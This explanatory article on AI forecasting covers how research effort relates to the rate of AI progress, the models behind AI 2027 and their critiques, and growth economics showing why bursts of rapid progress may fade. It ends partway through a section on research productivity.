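# Research effort and the rate of progress in AI forecasting: why bursts of rapid advance may not extrapolate

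## What research effort and rate of progress mean

Forecasts of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a skilled programmer or a leading scientist. Many of these forecasts depend on an assumption about how much faster AI improves when more research is done. AI companies put more money, staff and computing power into research every year, and their own models now do part of the work. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether a laboratory that does ten times as much research will improve its AI ten times as fast. They also have to decide how far into the future to extrapolate the pace of an unusually fast year or so. The answers depend on what counts as research and what counts as improvement, and people who write about AI use both words loosely.

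### From research effort to effects on the world

Research effort is the labour and experiment compute that go into research over a given period. The labour includes the work of human researchers and of AI systems that assist or replace them. Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas. It excludes the computing power used to train the final model or to run it for customers.

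Measuring research effort as a single quantity requires a convention for combining staff and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If staff account for a third of a laboratory's research spending, and their number grows by 30 per cent while everything else stays the same, effort grows by about 10 per cent. By this measure, a tenfold increase in effort means ten times as much of every input, and increasing only the staff tenfold raises effort by less, possibly a lot less.

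Activity is what people and machines do with the inputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. Some of this is easy to count. For example, staff at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A similar caution applies to labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human researchers' work, because a laboratory can get through a great deal of work without its models becoming much better.

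Progress is the change over a year in some stated measure of what models can do or of how cheaply a laboratory can train them. Effects on the world, in output, jobs, scientific results or harm, come later, and rapid progress need not produce them at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at the narrow skills that help to find better algorithms, while the broader skills that matter to the economy lag behind. In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked forecasters about progress and its effects separately. One question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, and another was whether, if it did, world energy consumption would halve or double within a single year.

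Inferring activity from inputs, progress from activity, or effects from progress requires an argument. Much of the disagreement about fast AI timelines is about whether such an argument exists.

### Four ways to measure progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model of a given quality took 100 units of computation last year and an equally good one takes 50 this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training computation needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months. The measured improvement depends somewhat on the capability level chosen, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022)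 notes that a low level tends to understate it.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In METR's example, a new model uses twice the computation of its predecessor, and its algorithms need half as much computation for the same result. Effective compute has grown fourfold, because the old algorithms would have needed four times the original computation to match the new model. A company can therefore raise effective compute by buying more chips, even if its algorithms don't improve.

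Neither quantity describes what a model can do. For that, the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The formula is

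expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI expects a model with an ECI of 140 to score 25 per cent, one at 145 to score 48 per cent and one at 150 to score 72 per cent. On a benchmark with a gentler slope the same ten points buy a smaller gain.

Epoch AI fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it scores everything else relative to those two. GPT-5 is therefore 20 points ahead, but it makes no sense to call it 15 per cent more capable. Even the equal spacing of the points depends partly on the curve that Epoch AI chose to fit.

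The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against the human times, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For GPT-5 that came to about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded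 on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. Its November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the time horizon ties capability to a quantity people can interpret, whereas the ECI loses that interpretability by combining many benchmarks. But time horizons are easy to over-interpret. METR (2026) cautions that a doubled time horizon does not mean that AI automates twice as much work, and that estimating a research speed-up from time horizons would require detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with AI.

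### What "twice as fast" means

Each year, a hypothetical laboratory with perfectly steady progress quadruples its effective compute and raises its best model's ECI score by ten points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points a year would mean about two doublings a year.

| Year | Effective compute (start = 1) | ECI | Time horizon |
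|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 4 | 140 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 16 | 150 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 64 | 160 | 64 hours |

This laboratory progresses at a steady rate, and its ECI score rises in a straight line. Charts of its time horizon in hours and its effective compute still curve steeply upward. The time horizon, for example, grows by 3 hours in the first year and by 48 in the third. Both curves become straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. A steep curve on an ordinary chart is therefore not evidence of acceleration, which would appear as an upward bend in the line on a logarithmic chart.

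If the laboratory progresses twice as fast, it gains 20 ECI points a year and its effective compute doubles four times a year, growing by a factor of 16. Doubling the yearly factor from 4 to 8 would give only three doublings a year, which is 1.5 times the original rate.

It also matters which part of progress has sped up. Suppose the laboratory's yearly fourfold gain consists of one doubling from algorithms and one from more chips. If AI assistance triples the pace of algorithmic progress while chip purchases continue as before, the laboratory gets three doublings a year from algorithms and one from chips, for a total of four instead of two. Algorithmic efficiency is then improving three times as fast as before, and effective compute twice as fast.

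Claims about speed therefore need a stated measure. METR's survey counted progress as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a claim that also needs a stated measure. Whether progress has accelerated at all can even depend on the measure chosen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

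### Three versions of the assumption

The simplest form of the assumption is that progress is proportional to effort. Suppose the rate of progress is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year. A laboratory that manages one doubling a year should then manage ten if it multiplies its effort by ten. Its efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in a year instead of twofold, so the assumption is a strong one. The usual objection is diminishing returns: researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that faster growth in the inputs to AI research does not guarantee faster results, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

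A more careful version uses calendar time. The forecaster estimates how many years human researchers would need to reach a milestone without AI's help, then divides by the progress multiplier, the ratio of the speed of progress with AI's help to the speed without it. If the milestone would take people ten years and the multiplier is five, it is two years away. In *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a multiplier of five means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

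This version can hold even if progress isn't proportional to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an imagined AI that makes coding about 100 times faster a progress multiplier of only five, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. A forecaster can also allow for diminishing returns by lengthening the human-only estimate. Dividing that estimate by the multiplier is therefore not a problem in itself, but the result depends on both numbers, and in particular on whether a multiplier that fits today's research problems will also fit the unfamiliar ones on the way to the milestone.

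The remaining version assumes, without any theory of research, that the latest pace will continue. Forecasters rely on it when they treat a burst, a period in which progress runs well above its earlier trend, as the new normal. It can be wrong even when the other two versions are right. Suppose progress is proportional to effort, and a laboratory normally gets one doubling of efficiency a year. For one year it triples its effort by borrowing chips from its product teams and hiring contractors, and it gets three doublings. Then the chips go back, the contractors leave, and it returns to one doubling a year. A forecaster who extended the burst over five years, counting the first, would predict 15 doublings, but the laboratory would get seven. The forecast of efficiency would be too high by a factor of 256, even though progress stayed proportional to effort throughout.

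Dividing by a multiplier doesn't help here either, because it doesn't show what next year's multiplier will be. A burst may also have causes other than research effort. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, commenter matheus popst suggests that laboratories may be seeing a temporary acceleration because they are scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. Laboratories can afford to increase spending on a method quickly when they have spent almost nothing on it, but they can't keep increasing it at the same rate once the method takes up a large part of the budget.

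Extending the latest pace can also produce a forecast date that is too late. AI labour is one of the inputs to research, so better models can add to the effort that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration when the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. If that happened, a forecaster who extended a burst at a constant pace would underestimate later progress.

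## How forecasting models turn research effort into early dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. It came with two quantitative forecasts. One estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The other estimates how long the company will then need to reach superintelligence. Both forecasts assume that AI will speed up the research that improves AI, and the dates depend heavily on the size of that speed-up.

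### Getting to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate the coder's arrival in two ways. The simpler way extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon. They start with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and assume that this horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thinks the coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of human work, while Lifland puts it at ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than the work inside an AI company and a model may need a very long horizon on them before it can do that work.

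Ten working years come to about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes. The horizon must therefore double a little over 16 times, which takes six years at 4.5 months per doubling. Jurkovic's threshold takes ten doublings, or a bit under four years.

Both forecasters also consider a faster path, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They reason that someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas moving from one-day to two-day tasks requires more new skills. On this path, Lifland's 16 doublings take about three years instead of six. Lifland gives the steady and faster paths a 45 per cent probability each and a slowdown 10 per cent; Jurkovic's probabilities are similar. They then add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have their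 newest models before the public does.

The calculation so far leaves out AI's own help with research. To include it, Lifland and Jurkovic measure the remaining distance in "2024-months", each equal to the progress the field made in one month of 2024, and let companies cover that distance faster as their models improve. On Lifland's central figures, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. In this model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so overall progress at that point is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. Over the whole steady path, the speed-ups cut Lifland's wait from about 76 months to about 40.

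The more elaborate method starts from the date AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and adds time for each gap that would remain between such a model and a superhuman coder. Lifland allows 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 7 for cost and speed, 3 for handling parallel projects and specialised skills, and 5.5 for anything the list has missed. The total is a little over 42 months before any speed-up. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated about 75 months for the same list.

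The median forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder, which allowed for influences outside both models such as geopolitics, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. All three were later than the story's date of 2027, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models.

### From the coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and they place two milestones between it and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), can do the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. It works 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. The second, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the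 same company. ASI is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or extra computing power. They also give each milestone a progress multiplier. The first three columns below show their median estimates, and the last two show the resulting calendar time.

| Gap | Human-only time | Progress multiplier, start to end | Time if the multiplier stays at its starting value | Time if it rises along the way |
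|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Whole path | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 | 23 months | 10 months |

The basic operation is a division. Nineteen years of human research takes about nine months at a multiplier of 25, and nearly four years at a multiplier of 5. The forecast is faster than the plain division because the multiplier keeps climbing while the work goes on. If a gap takes G human-only years and the multiplier climbs exponentially from a to b as researchers cross it, the calendar time is

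G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the 19-year gap this gives 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.3, or about 0.3 years, which matches the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. Those 13 months differ slightly from the total in the table because medians don't add up exactly, and because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

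Most of the 118 years lie in the final gap, where the forecast's multipliers are also highest. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the 118 years would take about five, and superintelligence would arrive in 2032. With a constant multiplier of 5, it would arrive around 2050.

### Whether the forecast equates effort with progress

The takeoff forecast derives its 19-year gap from a rule of diminishing returns, so it does not treat ten times the research as ten times the progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every doubling of cumulative research effort improves AI's research ability by the same factor. They estimate that the field will have put in about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time an AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. Getting from there to the SAR would take humans five more years, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next gap is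 twice as large on their scale of ability, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, or 2.25 times overall. That raises it from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of about 19 years.

Diminishing returns also limit the multiplier. Thirty times as many researchers working 30 times as fast supply 900 times as much labour, yet the SAR's progress multiplier is only 25. The forecasters set it far below 900 because the researchers must share the same chips and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less.

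The April version of the timelines forecast was more open to this criticism because it sped up progress as AI improved without fully modelling how the easier discoveries run out. In May 2025 Lifland rebuilt that part so that labour and computing power combine into research effort, and each doubling of total effort yields the same amount of progress. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, that change alone delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 months in the time horizon method and 8 months in the method based on gaps. The original model had therefore overestimated the progress from extra effort, although by much less than a strictly proportional rule would have.

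A rule with diminishing returns can still produce an early date if its inputs are optimistic. In the calculation above, suppose humans would need ten years instead of five to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to the SAR. The total then doubles, from 10 to 20 years. The next gap requires two more doublings, to 80, and takes 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland work through both cases. Their 80 per cent range for this gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last gap from 2.4 years to a million.

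### Where the multipliers come from

Nobody has observed a superhuman AI researcher, so its multiplier has to be a judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. For the superhuman coder, they list ways experiments might become more productive if coding took almost no effort. A company could concentrate its chips on its best project (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), lose fewer experiments to bugs (1.2 to 2) and make each one more informative (1.1 to 1.5). They also reduce the estimate because copies of one AI would share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5 and describe as "just a guess".

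Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways. Extending the list they had used for the coder gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Another estimate starts with human researchers who think 30 times faster but have no more chips, so they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had said they would work at about 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40 per cent for frontier companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 0.22 is about 7, which they multiplied by 3 for the larger number of researchers and by 2.5 for raising them all to the standard of the best. They then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity and arrived at 26.

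The remaining estimate started with answers that five current or former employees of frontier AI companies gave to an earlier survey. It asked how much faster AI progress would go with 30 copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times and averaged around 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average because the question covered progress from computing power as well as from algorithms, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for the quality of the researchers, which gave 24.

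The closeness of 24 and 26 offers limited reassurance, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The range around 26 is also wide, from 8 to 139. If the multiplier stayed constant, the 19-year gap would take seven weeks at 139 and more than two years at 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model, so the wide ranges they give for their dates don't include it.

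The FutureSearch forecasts show how much this judgement can matter. FutureSearch estimated that humans alone would take 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years. But with AI's help, FutureSearch expected this to take one calendar year, compared with their 0.3 years. Dividing the medians gives a crude average multiplier of about 12 for FutureSearch and more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

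### The argument over curves

The best-known criticism of the timelines forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, for which a computational physicist who blogs as titotal rebuilt the equations from the published code. Much of the critique concerns the faster path, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and infinitely many of them take only 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

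The forecasters answered the nanosecond example by saying that nobody should change the starting horizon on its own. Their curve links the speed of doubling to how capable the AI already is, so a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon should start with much slower doublings. They also defended the curve's general shape, arguing that an AI that could do every task human coders can do, however long those tasks take them, would have an infinite time horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

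This argument supports an eventual upward bend, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun at 15 minutes or that 10 per cent is the right rate. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without considering what the estimates would imply for the model, and concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The original forecast used exactly 10 per cent in every simulation of the faster path. Lifland added uncertainty about the rate in May 2025.

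titotal also objected that even the path labelled "exponential" bends upward, because the simulation adds AI's help with research to every path. In one set of simulations, removing that help moved Lifland's median date four years later. And when titotal ran the equations backward, they implied that AI had made algorithmic research run at about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022. Read literally, AI tools would have been slowing researchers down by 40 per cent, whereas Jurkovic believed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

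The forecasters traced this result to a bug. They had meant only the speedup from AI to grow exponentially, from its starting value of 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole research speed multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland and Jurkovic now explain that halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The final multiplier was the same either way, but the program overstated how much AI would speed up research before that point. Correcting this made the median date about nine months later.

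They also accepted several smaller points. They withdrew an argument for faster growth based on companies releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that, if anything, it counted against faster growth. They conceded that a widely shared graph did not come from their model and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. They rejected most of the other criticisms and said that a flawed model was still better than intuition alone.

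Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted the forecasters to repair the time horizon method. The forecasters say the repairs moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. These shifts came almost entirely from changes to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI, so the original date was sensitive to choices that few readers would have noticed.

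titotal's broader point was that METR's data can't settle which curve is right. The critique draws six curves that all arguably fit the eleven data points then available, if one accepts a reason for ignoring some of them. Depending on the curve, Lifland's ten-year threshold falls in 2026, in 2035 or never. One of the six treats the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 as the new normal, and another treats it as the last gasp before a plateau. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

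### One speed for many kinds of work

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects to the takeoff forecast's use of a single multiplier for all AI research. AI companies have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and Newman expects the list to grow as models move into law, business and other fields. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole, and a multiplier of 2,000 leaves almost no room for such parts.

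Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection. They imagine an AI that is bad at carrying out experiments but brilliant at choosing them. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, much better choices could more than double the rate of progress. Newman accepts that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but doubts that every bottleneck can be offset this way. For example, if a company can't tell whether its model's answers to subjective questions are good, faster progress elsewhere may not help it improve them.

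In the discussion, Lifland and others pointed out that a SAR has to do everything that researchers and engineers do to improve AI at such a company, so no remaining human research task can slow it down once it exists, although it may still have to wait for computing power. Newman agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

The disagreement then moved to the estimate of four human-only years to get from a superhuman coder to the SAR. Newman thinks this is too short if the SAR must be able to do all of that varied work. A broad definition of the SAR makes the multiplier of 25 easier to defend but the milestone harder to reach. Readers who combine the multiplier from the broad definition with the four years from a narrower one will get a date that is too early.

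Newman also points out that most of the forecast's guesses depend on earlier ones, so confidence in the final date should be much lower than in any single step. Large projects also tend to run late because planners don't foresee all the difficulties. Lifland thought this a reasonable criticism, but didn't give it much weight. Three years earlier, Lifland's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do people's cognitive work in general, had been around 2060. It had since moved to about 2031, partly because AI had done better on benchmarks than Lifland expected. Correcting for overoptimism would have made the earlier forecast worse.

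### Davidson's model and its successor

*AI 2027* takes its rule for diminishing returns from a model that Tom Davidson built for the funder Open Philanthropy and published in 2023. Davidson started from Bio Anchors, an older forecasting method that estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms then lower this requirement each year while companies pay for larger training runs, and AGI arrives when the largest runs reach the requirement. Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms and chips improve at steady rates, but Davidson made those rates depend on research spending, using growth models from economics in which discoveries become harder to find. He also let AI take over research tasks gradually before it could do all of them.

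Davidson's model centres on the gap between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that crossing this gap takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. AI that automated 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make that research about 1.3 times as fast, rising to about 1.8 times at 40 per cent. These speed-ups are far smaller than *AI 2027*'s multipliers, partly because they describe an earlier stage, when people still do most of the work. Even so, automation cut the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5 in the simulations.

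Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance that the crossing would take less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than three. These odds depended on a very high estimate of the computation needed for AGI. Lowering that estimate by a factor of about 100,000 raised the chance of a crossing in under a year to 40 per cent. Kokotajlo has since said that some of Davidson's key parameters were far off, and that correcting them moves the model's median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

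Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted Davidson's rule but assumed much higher returns to research effort. Their figures imply an r of about 4, meaning that AI's research ability doubles four times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by 2025. Davidson bases the estimate mainly on how much less computation newer algorithms need to match the performance of older ones, then doubles it to allow for new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that doubling is too small, because some new abilities may have been out of reach for the older algorithms at any scale. Their higher figure relies on this judgement, which may be right, but such gains are hard to measure.

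In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both *AI 2027* models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which runs from the present to superintelligence in three stages. AI first automates coding fully, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then automates research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself in a possible intelligence explosion. The new model omits the RE-Bench step but keeps the upward bend in the time horizon, in a slightly milder form. On Lifland's central setting, each doubling takes 8 per cent less effective compute, measured in factors of ten, than the one before. Lifland also starts from a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of 4.5.

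The new model's date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the difference to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. Lifland's central estimate was that AI was then making software research only about 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

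## Why steady progress needs growing effort

The rule of diminishing returns in Davidson's model and in *AI 2027* comes from the economics of growth. Several theories of the early 1990s implied that if a country put more people into research, its technology would improve faster permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the history of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and changed one of those theories to fit. In his version, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, because that limits how fast the number of researchers can grow.

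### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and from the progress already made. In its simplest form, Jones's equation is

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level reached so far, such as a country's productivity or an AI laboratory's algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate g is the proportional increase in A per year, and R is research effort.

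The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel. Researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries, so ten times as many researchers may produce less than ten times as much. There is no penalty when λ = 1. With λ = 0.75, a common assumption, twice the effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and a hundred times the effort makes it about 32 times as fast.

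The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. The simplest assumption in AI forecasting, that ten times the effort brings ten times the progress, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in this equation.

When β is positive, researchers can stay equally good at their jobs while the growth rate of A falls. If λ = β = 1 and effort is constant, they add the same amount to A every year, but each addition is a smaller percentage of a larger total. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two, the third takes four, and the first ten take 1,023 years in total.

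In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones explains what other values of β imply. If β is below 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive, so constant effort adds more to A each year, though still not a constant percentage. If β is above 1, each addition of the same size takes more work than the last.

### Where the pace settles

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The term R^λ then grows at the rate λn, which speeds progress up. Meanwhile A grows at the rate g, so the term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, which slows progress down. The proportional change in g is the difference between the two:

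change in g = λn − βg

When progress is fast, βg is larger than λn and progress slows. When progress is slow, the opposite happens. The pace settles where the two terms are equal, at

g = λn / β

This result doesn't depend on the amount of effort. A laboratory with 10,000 researchers and one with 100 end up progressing at the same rate if both grow their research effort by 20 per cent a year and face the same λ and β, though the larger one will have reached a higher level of efficiency. If either laboratory stops increasing its effort, n becomes zero and its rate of progress declines towards zero.

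A long record of steady progress can mislead a forecaster, because the progress may look like a property of the technology when it has depended on budgets that grew every year.

### Ten times the effort, once

With λ = β = 1 again, suppose a laboratory's effort normally grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5 a year, or about 65 per cent over twelve months. The normal rate of progress is then also 0.5 a year, which doubles efficiency roughly every 17 months. Now suppose the laboratory multiplies its effort by ten overnight, and effort then keeps growing at its old rate from the new level.

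Progress at first runs at ten times its normal pace. After t years, the ratio of the actual pace to the normal one is

1 / (1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.5t))

The table gives the results. A "normal year" is the progress the laboratory would have made in a year without the jump.

| Years since the jump | Pace compared with normal | Progress so far, in normal years | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 0 | 0 |
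| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.0 | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 5.8 | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 1.14 times | 8.3 | 4.3 years |
| Long run | Normal | – | 4.6 years |

In the first year the laboratory makes four years' worth of progress. A forecaster who saw only that year and expected three more like it would predict 16 years' worth of progress over the four years, but the laboratory would make a little over eight. Its progress slows because it has reached the harder problems sooner, even though it has kept all its new staff and chips and continued adding to them at the usual rate.

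The laboratory keeps its lead, which approaches 4.6 years. Its effort would have taken that long to increase tenfold at its normal rate of growth, so the jump in effect brings later effort forward. The lead approaches the same value for any positive λ and β. A lower λ makes the initial burst smaller and longer (with λ = 0.75 it starts at 5.6 times the normal pace). A different β changes the normal pace but not the shape of the burst relative to that pace.

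A temporary increase does worse. If the laboratory returns to its old budget after one year, progress drops to about a fifth of its normal pace, because the laboratory has already found the ideas that its usual staff would have found over the next three years. Four years later, its three-year lead has shrunk to less than ten months. By contrast, the laboratory that borrowed chips in the earlier example returned to its normal pace, because its progress was proportional to effort.

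Many inventions work like a one-off increase in effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including some who were working on better photocopiers. Photocopiers therefore contributed slightly to their own improvement, but the effect died out almost at once. AI would be different if each improvement added substantially to the effort behind the next one, because n would then depend on A instead of being set by hiring and chip purchases.

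### How long a burst can last

A burst fades faster when λn is larger, and so when effort normally grows faster. In the example, effort grows very fast, and the burst is mostly over within two years. In the wider economy, research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year. At that growth rate, with λ = 1, a tenfold jump in effort would leave progress still at 2.5 times its normal pace after a decade, and the eventual lead would be 58 years.

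Jones's 2021 paper argues that the United States has been in a slow burst of this kind. Its income per person has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which looks as dependable as any trend in economics. But population growth, the only permanent source of growth in Jones's model, accounts for about 20 per cent of the growth since 1950. The rest came from longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs and resources to firms, and a rising share of people in research around the world.

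None of these can continue indefinitely. For example, if each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. Once every researcher has 20 years, the gain stops growing. Jones concludes that growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly, but also lists forces that might prevent this, including talented people who have so far had no chance to do research and AI that replaces researchers.

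The American case is evidence against using the equation to predict that a particular burst is about to end. A forecaster in 1970 who fully understood the model and bet that growth would slow to its long-run rate within ten years would have been wrong. Forecasters can use the equation to identify what has to keep growing, but they have to find out separately how long it can.

### Chips, crops and medicine

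*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to test empirically whether β is above zero. It compares the growth rate of some output with the number of researchers working on it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, more researchers would mean faster growth, and growth per researcher would stay roughly constant. To estimate the number of researchers, the paper divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as more research.

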